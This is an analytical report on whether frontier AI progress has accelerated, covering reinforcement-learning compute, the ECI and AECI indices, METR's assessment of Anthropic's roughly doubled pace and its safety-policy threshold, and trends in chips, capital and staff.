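A similar limit may apply to training. Reinforcement learning at first used a very small share of training compute, so companies could scale it up quickly without spending much more in total. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. If the faster trend depended on this rapid scale-up, it should then slow down.

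Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning takes 1% of it. If that share rises to 10% after a year, the compute for reinforcement learning has grown 40-fold. If the share reaches 50% a year later, it has grown another 20-fold. After that the share can at most double, so growth soon falls to about fourfold a year. The models would keep their gains but improve at roughly the old rate. This would be the curve A described earlier, with its jump spread over a couple of years.

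Reinforcement learning does seem to have started as a small share of training compute. In its notes, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3 used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. It puts the figure for Grok 3 between 1% and 10%, assuming Grok 3 used a tenth as much reinforcement learning compute as Grok 4. The estimate for Grok 4 ranges from 10% to 100%, and xAI's launch material implied the higher figure. These numbers are rough, but if 100% is right, at least one company had used up most of the room to scale up reinforcement learning easily by July 2025.

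The link between compute and the pace of progress is less certain. Grok 4 scored 146.9 on the ECI and o3 scored 147.1, although Grok 4 may have used many times as much compute for reinforcement learning. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt recalled fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, with horizons reaching eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and there were no very large jumps. If better tasks and methods matter as much as compute, the gains could be slower than expected at first and last longer after the share stops rising.

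*METR Time Horizons* nevertheless offers a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as its best guess, arguing that reinforcement learning could probably not keep scaling at that speed for much more than another year. It calculates that two years of doublings every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old seven-month trend would have. This lead amounts to roughly two extra years of progress at the old rate, and it would remain even if the old trend then returned.

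One reader of the post thought the slowdown was already visible in the 80% time horizons, which had risen quickly up to o3 and then returned to their earlier slope. Another noted that Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon looked very long, lay close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. This is a fair reason to doubt the 50% figures. But the failures on trivial tasks that lengthened Opus 4.6's 50% horizon also shortened its 80% horizon, so the 80% chart may understate recent progress while the 50% chart overstates it.

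The ECI shows no slowdown up to June 2026. The reasoning frontier gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If growth had returned to about six points a year at the start of 2026, the frontier would have been near 159 in June, but it was at 162.5. No model in Epoch AI's data beat that score in the next two months, but the frontier had twice gone more than three months without a new record since o1-mini. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update also found software horizons still growing exponentially.

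These results count against an early slowdown, but they don't refute the argument about reinforcement learning. Other gains may have arrived as its contribution faded, and a series of temporary gains can keep a trend straight for years if each arrives before the last runs out. OpenAI's pretraining loss, for example, has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, interprets this as OpenAI catching up by fixing long-standing problems with pretraining and applying two years of accumulated research at once. And if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's change in late 2025 was the same reinforcement-learning speed-up arriving later, the frontier has kept advancing at the same rate partly because Anthropic took the lead just as it began to improve faster.

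On this account, it is odd that the ECI did not bend upwards when OpenAI's pretraining did. A fading contribution from reinforcement learning could explain this. Another possible explanation is METR's hypothesis, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which pretraining loss does not capture.

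A slowdown that began in the second half of 2026 would be hard to see so soon. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models projects a score of 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. A return to the old slope in June would have put the frontier at about 165 by then, at the lower edge of that interval. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index, so comparisons with the newest scores also need care.

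## Whether progress sped up again after October 2025

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, which had come less than three months after Opus 4.5. Mythos was much better at breaking into computer systems, and close followers of AI began to ask whether progress had sped up a second time. The two capability indices seemed to conflict. Anthropic's own index showed that the company had made about six months' worth of progress in two months, while the public ECI placed the new model close to the trend that had held since 2024.

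### One set of scores, two trends

Anthropic's index, the AECI, works like the ECI but combines a different and probably larger set of benchmarks. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference, but the best guess was that the AECI contains more coding and more agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps using software tools, while the top of the ECI depends more on mathematics. The scales also have different anchors, and Anthropic apparently tied its own to the wrong version of an older Claude model, which made its numbers too high. A score of 160 on one index therefore doesn't correspond to 160 on the other.

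Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a larger figure than Todd does for the same step. With only two months between the models, a one-point error changes the estimate by almost a month.

Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview, so outsiders estimated one by converting Anthropic's AECI figures to the public scale. They got about 161, which was probably slightly too high. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the frontier would have reached 160 by April 2026, so Mythos looked roughly in line with that rate.

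As one of Todd's readers pointed out, both results therefore came from the same data, so the public score was not an independent check on Anthropic's. The AECI chart compared Mythos with earlier Anthropic models, while the converted score compared it with models from all developers. Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on the public index, so a model could be far above Anthropic's old trend and still close to the industry's.

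### Todd's four explanations

Todd considered four reasons why Mythos might be ahead of trend on agentic coding. It could have been chance, since a single model barely moves a trend line, or Anthropic could have been catching up. The cause could also have been the unusually large, one-off training run described earlier. Forecasting AI Futures found some support for this in leaked information about Capybara, a new tier of Anthropic models larger than the Opus models, but found no reliable estimates of the compute used to train them. Claude Opus 4.7 also fits this explanation. Anthropic released it after Mythos Preview, but it scored only about one point above the old AECI line, within the margin of error. If much better methods had produced Mythos, they should have helped Opus 4.7 too.

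Another possibility was that models were acquiring general skills such as planning and correcting their own mistakes. A model that can use those skills on a task lasting weeks might manage one lasting months without learning much more, and its time horizon would then grow faster and faster. A reader of Todd's post doubted this because people's abilities don't extend that way. A junior developer who can build a major feature over several weeks can't necessarily direct a project with a million lines of code.

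The last explanation was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company was improving its models three times as fast. Todd thought the productivity gains were too small to explain this. Even if staff were right about how much Mythos helped them, Anthropic estimated that that help would less than double the overall pace of progress, and researchers had only weaker models to help them while developing Mythos.

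Todd thought chance and a large training run were the most plausible of the four explanations, but couldn't rule out any of them and concluded that it was too early to tell. If the cause was a lucky result or a one-off increase in compute, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. If it was general skills or faster research, later models should move further and further above the old trend. Todd therefore suggested watching whether the next one or two major releases also beat the trend.

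### What METR measured

METR had more evidence by the autumn. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

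The data included models that Anthropic had not released. METR dated each of these by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which let METR place them on the same timeline as the public models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores Anthropic had measured.

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) estimates the recent trend in METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

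The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

That assumption matters so much because Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks. The ECI formula counts a rise from 95% to 97% as more than six times the capability gain of a rise from 50% to 52% on the same benchmark. This is reasonable if the last few questions are that much harder. If they are only a little harder, the formula exaggerates the newest models' progress, and if they are even harder than it assumes, it understates that progress. The objection that these scales have no natural unit therefore has a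 practical consequence, because measured progress hardly accelerates or almost triples in speed depending on the scale.

METR also considered evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

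### A jump, a steeper slope or both

Evidence from unreleased models helped most with the question Todd had left open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models are too far above the old trend for that explanation. They also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, in Anthropic's documentation for one of its small Haiku models, to METR's 1.9 times. This was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

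The internal models' scores don't rule out a jump followed by a steeper slope. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the scores after it quite well. The ratio was 1.69 if the steeper slope began ten weeks after Anthropic staff first had Mythos, to allow time for its help to affect new models. Either would still be a large acceleration, but part of the apparent doubling would be a one-time gain by Anthropic.

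dprkay's own guess was that Anthropic had reached about twice the old rate only recently, after running at about 1.5 times for much of 2026. In that case progress was still speeding up when METR looked. But the margins of error on the scores are wide, and dprkay also allowed that the pattern might be noise that happened to match people's expectations.

After METR finished, Kaplan mentioned in a post of 4 December 2026 that an internal Anthropic model had scored 186.3 on the AECI. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compared this with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, released in November. The 6.9-point gap equals about three months of progress at the recent rate, or more than five at the old one. One of Lifland's readers calculated that a model continuing the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have scored about 185 in mid-November, so the new model is close to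 the faster trend and gives no sign that Anthropic has slowed down.

### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two readings of the gap.

Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been faster than its index showed. If the recent rate is 29 points a year and is 1.4 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 21 points a year instead of 15. A good part of the apparent doubling would then come from a baseline that was too low. METR also listed an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as a reason the true acceleration might be smaller than it looked.

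The other reading is that competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Their scores would then overstate their models' general abilities, so the figure from Anthropic's models alone would be better.

METR's two readings lead to different conclusions about Anthropic, and the published evidence isn't enough to choose between them. Outsiders can't easily observe tuning, and they would need the underlying benchmark results to check the older AECI scores. In the spring, Forecasting AI Futures had raised the opposite worry, that Anthropic might optimise its models for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate its AECI scores. The 1.9 would then be too high for a reason that neither of METR's readings covers.

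### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and much less sure about the cause it favours. Anthropic was still using more compute for each generation of models, but it had done so before October 2025 too, and steady growth in compute would only have maintained the old pace. This is strong evidence against a compute surge as the explanation for the new slope, but what it means for Mythos is less clear. Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 that dprkay found it hard not to assume a jump in compute, but dprkay also suggested that Mythos might have been on the normal compute trend and Opus 4.7 well below it.

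METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled, for example, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. Brinsa reports that one researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

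For late 2025, though, METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the initial speed-up. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's view that OpenAI's 2024 speed-up from reinforcement learning was simply reaching Anthropic late. nostalgebraist adds that Anthropic's break is visible in the public ECI, without any internal models, and that, like OpenAI's, it is a sudden change to a slope about twice as steep. Coding agents are unlikely to explain OpenAI's break, so a similar one a year later is not by itself evidence that AI was doing the research.

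nostalgebraist's explanation and METR's can both be right about different months. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have kept it going. But if the AECI really has risen in a straight line since October 2025, AI's contribution must have grown at about the same speed as the other one faded, which would be something of a coincidence. A slope that steepened in stages, as dprkay suspects, would fit a change of cause more naturally.

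Progress also depends on research compute, which researchers use to test ideas before they train a finished model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this compute probably grew too. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone then raises the rate of progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. After accounting for the growth in research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

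The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, not its accounts, as evidence of the extra compute, so it doesn't refute METR's 80%. It does show that "due to AI" can have two meanings. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, one could credit AI with both the chips and the additional progress, since neither would have come without it. But the chips are still an outside input, so an acceleration that needs a growing supply of them is not self-sustaining, however much of it one credits to AI.

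### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other AI developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

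METR published a chart of AECI scores, with unreleased models under neutral names such as "Model 2". Outsiders can fit their own trend lines to it, as dprkay did, but they cannot recalculate the scores. They have even less information for checking the cause of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI. Anthropic also redacted the reasons for concluding that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration.

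Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers who trust METR have reason to give its overall judgement more weight than the AECI calculation, but not to treat the redacted evidence as decisive.

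METR disclosed several things that bear on how far to trust it. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also noted that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

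In a December post, Kaplan made a little more of this kind of evidence public by sharing Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, in response to OpenAI's release of its own. But pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, so it can't show how fast Anthropic's finished models were improving.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Whether the figure is slightly above or below two matters because Anthropic has made a doubling of the pace of progress one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for this threshold in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest rate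 it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that the speedup came from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic addressed this question in its August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products, and that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2", as quoted by Brinsa. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

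The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. Using figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement fairly summarized Anthropic's central estimate but omitted how close it was to the threshold.

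METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the larger assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had already criticized how Anthropic argued such a case. METR accepted in its review of the company's February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it, which the threshold in the July policy is meant to detect.

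In early November, Anthropic said in the registration document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

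The policy's wording can support both positions. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, may not include the fastest rate Anthropic sustained without much help from AI. If an earlier period was faster, the company would have to speed up more to reach a doubling. On the other hand, AI was already helping with code by the end of METR's period, which would make the baseline too high and the measured acceleration too low. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR measured well-specified tasks. If the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models is more accurate, Anthropic is well short of a doubling.

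No current measurement is precise enough to show whether Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled. The policy's wording favours Cotra's view, though, because it requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling and that the link to AI be plausible. Waiting for a measurement clearly above two would also defeat the purpose of an early warning. If Cotra is right, AI must be helping considerably, since doubling overall progress would require multiplying researchers' work by much more than two.

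### The public index as a check

Epoch AI's public index covers all companies and doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, so it provides a partial check on whether progress sped up a second time. The result depends heavily on where one splits the data and where one ends it.

| Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 14.9 | 1.0 |
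| o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 12.8 | GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 18.2 | 1.4 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 12.8 | GPT-5 Pro to late July 2026 | 15.4 | 1.2 |

All three rows use the same frontier. GPT-5 Pro scored only a fraction of a point more than GPT-5, so the frontier barely rose between August and October 2025. Counting those two flat months in the earlier period lowers its rate and makes the later period look faster, but the acceleration disappears if they are counted in the later period instead.

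The end date has a similar effect. A period that ends on the day of a new record includes the whole gain but none of the wait for the next record. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by late July, so extending the period to then adds about six weeks but no points, and the rate falls from 18.2 to 15.4. Errors in the scores matter just as much over such a short period. If Claude Fable 5's true score were two points lower, the rate to June would also be about 15.

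Still, a doubling of the pace fits the data poorly. If the frontier as a whole had begun to improve at 25.6 points a year in October 2025, instead of 12.8, it would have reached about 167 by June 2026, but it was at 162.5. An increase of 20% or 40% fits the data, as does no increase.

This is compatible with METR's finding, because a company that starts behind can double its pace without doubling the pace of the frontier. nostalgebraist makes the same point about the longer record. OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up only once. If the whole industry had sped up twice, in 2024 and again in 2025, the frontier would now be rising about four times as fast as before the first reasoning models.

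The public data could miss an acceleration that began recently. Claude Fable 5's record dates from June, whereas METR's judgement is about Anthropic as of October and draws on models that nobody outside the company could test. If dprkay is right that the doubling came late, it would appear in the public index only with models released from autumn 2026 onwards.

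## Chips, capital and staff: AI research as an industry

The clearest earlier change of growth regime in AI was in an input, the compute used to train leading models. It had been growing by about half each year, but around 2010 it began to quadruple each year. From about 2015, a few large companies trained models on budgets that nobody else could match. Both recent speed-ups in capability occurred in the industry that grew out of these changes, so more chips, money and staff are obvious possible causes.

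### The eras of training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952. They described three trends:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| 2010 to 2022, regular scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
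| Late 2015 to 2022, large scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |

The first trend roughly matches Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In that period, researchers got more compute mostly because chips improved. After 2010, training compute grew much faster than chips improved, so researchers must have used more chips for longer, at greater cost. The large-scale trend began with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. This trend started at about a hundred times the compute of the regular trend but then grew more slowly, so it was a jump in the level of compute rather than a rise in its growth rate.

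The evidence for a break around 2010 is strong. The plausible doubling times are 17 to 29 months before it and 4 to 9 months after it, and moving the start of the second period to 2012 barely changes the result. The evidence for a third era is much weaker. Sevilla and colleagues chose which models belonged to it by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. When they looked only at record-setting models, they found the same pace before and after September 2015.

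Their review of earlier work also shows that trends measured over short periods can be badly misleading. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez found, from 15 systems, that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Three years later Lyzhov found that it had taken more than two years to double since 2018. The longer record shows neither the explosion nor the stall that these two results suggest.

Later data support the second trend better than the third. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives growth of 4.1 times a year since 2010. For the largest language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The slower growth of 2.3 times a year therefore didn't last, and the third era now looks like a few companies reaching a new scale early. Their dominance has continued, and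 every model to hold the ECI record since GPT-4 has come from a company.

### What a research budget buys

Most of the research compute at these companies goes to work other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went into the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for testing ideas at various scales, generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips stand idle during debugging, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual calculations than of the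 spending.

A large budget speeds up research because it lets a company run many experiments at once. If one idea in ten works and each takes a month to test, a laboratory that tests one at a time waits ten months on average for a success, while one that tests thirty at once gets about three successes in the first month. Epoch AI calculates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that a company with the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half for research and training.

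Few organisations can afford the computing power for frontier AI research. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, while the final training of Grok 4 alone cost about $500 million. Smaller companies can save on experiments by learning from the leaders which ideas work. This may explain why MiniMax puts a larger share of its compute spending into final training runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

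A large model also depends on several teams finishing their work on time. Researchers test methods on small models and try to predict which will still help on a large one. Data teams select the text for pretraining and build the exercises and automatic checks for reinforcement learning. Hardware engineers keep many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. If any team falls behind, the company has to delay the model or change it.

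OpenAI seems to have changed its plans for this reason in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the company was under pressure from competitors and probably didn't have time to apply its new reinforcement-learning methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Chips for a larger run were of little use without high-quality exercises to train on and the know-how that comes from experiments, and OpenAI lacked both. It therefore applied the methods to a smaller model, which it released as GPT-5.

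### The inputs in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud providers. The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together they held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion.

| Input | Recent level | Growth in a year |
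|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 1.74 million H100 equivalents (end of 2025) | About 4 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | Nearly $10 billion (third quarter of 2026) | About 4 times |
| Largest single data centre | 300,000 H100 equivalents (June 2025) | 3.3 times |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | Nearly $700 billion (2026, expected) | About 1.7 times |

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so a company has to commit money on this scale long before it knows how good the resulting models will be.

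Staff cost much less than chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. In spring 2026 Anthropic had annualised revenue of $30 billion to $45 billion, or about $14 million per employee, which implies a workforce of only 2,100 to 3,200 people. By rough estimates, its staff triples each year and OpenAI's grows 1.7-fold. That lends some support to the Anthropic researcher who named hiring as the biggest cause of the company's acceleration, but if the staff had already been tripling each year, continuing to hire at that rate would only have maintained the earlier pace.

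### Why gains sped up while chip growth slowed

Growth in AI chip sales slowed at about the time capability scores on the ECI began to rise almost twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that ChatGPT had created, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is a drop from about 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

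The computing capacity available to OpenAI grew about fourfold each year, from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million a year after that, with no sign of the worldwide slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so their capacity could grow faster than the world's if they took a larger share. This explains why progress didn't slow down, but not why it sped up, because the largest training runs had been growing at a similar rate for years.

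Research took a smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024, so the growth in its research compute did not come from moving chips away from serving customers. Its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If each dollar bought 30% more computation in 2025, research compute grew about 2.3 times while total capacity more than quadrupled. The spending figures come partly from projections, but they would have to be far off for research's share to have risen.

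Within training, the shift was large and it helped. Until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. Epoch AI estimates in its article on GPT-5 that the new reasoning methods could cut the pretraining needed for a given performance about tenfold. A company could then spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training to match a model that used $200 million and $2 million. The factor varies between benchmarks and comes from limited data, but even a threefold or fourfold saving would equal most of a year's growth in training compute.

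The delay between making chips and finishing the models trained on them is another possible explanation. Chipmakers use the main components of a chip weeks or months before they sell it. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware, and a large training run then takes months more. Chips from the surge of 2023 would therefore have begun to affect finished models in 2024, when the scores started rising faster.

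But the ECI frontier kept rising by almost 15 points a year until June 2026. If capability followed chip sales with a delay of about a year, gains should have slowed in 2025. The best models also made little use of the extra chips in their final runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of them used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.6 times a year, hardly more than before 2010. Some runs were larger, but Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, didn't clearly outperform the best models from rival companies. The chips of 2023 may still have helped by allowing more experiments, which aren't counted in the training compute of finished models.

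Better methods are therefore the most convincing explanation for 2024. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding. The shift of compute towards reinforcement learning also fits this explanation, because it was worthwhile only once the methods worked. Chips still mattered for finding those methods, and developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute, including experiments, than developing GPT-4.5.

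Measuring chip supply by raw computing power may also understate what the newest chips can do. In one year, raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Reinforcement learning may benefit too, because it largely involves running a model on tasks. This extra capacity could affect progress in 2026, but it probably doesn't explain a change that began two years earlier.

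Anthropic's acceleration after October 2025 is harder to judge. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which leaves compute for experiments as a possible cause. Anthropic spent about $3 billion in total on compute in the first quarter of 2026, and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third. If research kept a constant share, the budget for experiments roughly tripled in half a year. That would support Tadepalli's argument that growing research compute explains much of the acceleration. However, customer demand was also rising very quickly and may have absorbed most of the increase, and part of the increase was due to higher prices. The increase also came too late to explain Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that spring.

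### What the rise in rental prices shows

The price of renting AI chips normally falls by about 30% a year as new generations become more efficient. In early 2026 it rose by about 30% in four months. At the usual rate it would have fallen by about 11% over that period, so renters paid almost 50% more than they would have if the trend had continued.

Todd treated rising chip prices as a possible sign of accelerating AI. An H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent, and Todd estimated that it could run about ten AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a typical American office worker, who earns about $50 an hour, companies would bid up the price of the chips that run it. A long rise in prices would then suggest that the value of AI work was growing faster than the supply of chips.

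The price rise is good evidence that demand outgrew supply in those months, and Axios reported that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. But the rise is only weak evidence about the pace of research, because a popular product can push up prices even if models aren't improving any faster. Coding agents were becoming very popular at the time, and Todd named them as a possible reason the rise might be only a blip. Epoch AI thought the most likely cause of the shortage was Anthropic and OpenAI, which were signing large contracts for more capacity.

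Higher prices also tend to slow research. When the price of computing power rises by 30%, a company with a fixed budget can buy 23% less of it. Companies that had rented chips on long contracts before the increase would have been less affected than those that still had to find capacity.

### If compute growth slows

OpenAI and Anthropic can't increase their compute faster than the world total indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the total instead grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, a more recent figure, they would have almost three quarters of it after three years. From then on, their growth would depend on how fast the world could make and install chips.

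To keep quadrupling its compute after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, and that spending may already be about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. But it doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because even constant spending would add chips for years, and companies could keep improving their methods.

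Some observers see money as the more immediate worry. The hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would force them to borrow more or use up reserves. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth at the leading companies.

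Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. Becker works at METR. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve through experiments that themselves need compute:

growth of the time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

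growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The exponent λ describes how strongly extra experimental compute speeds up the search for better methods, and β how quickly that search gets harder. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the two formulas combine:

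growth of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

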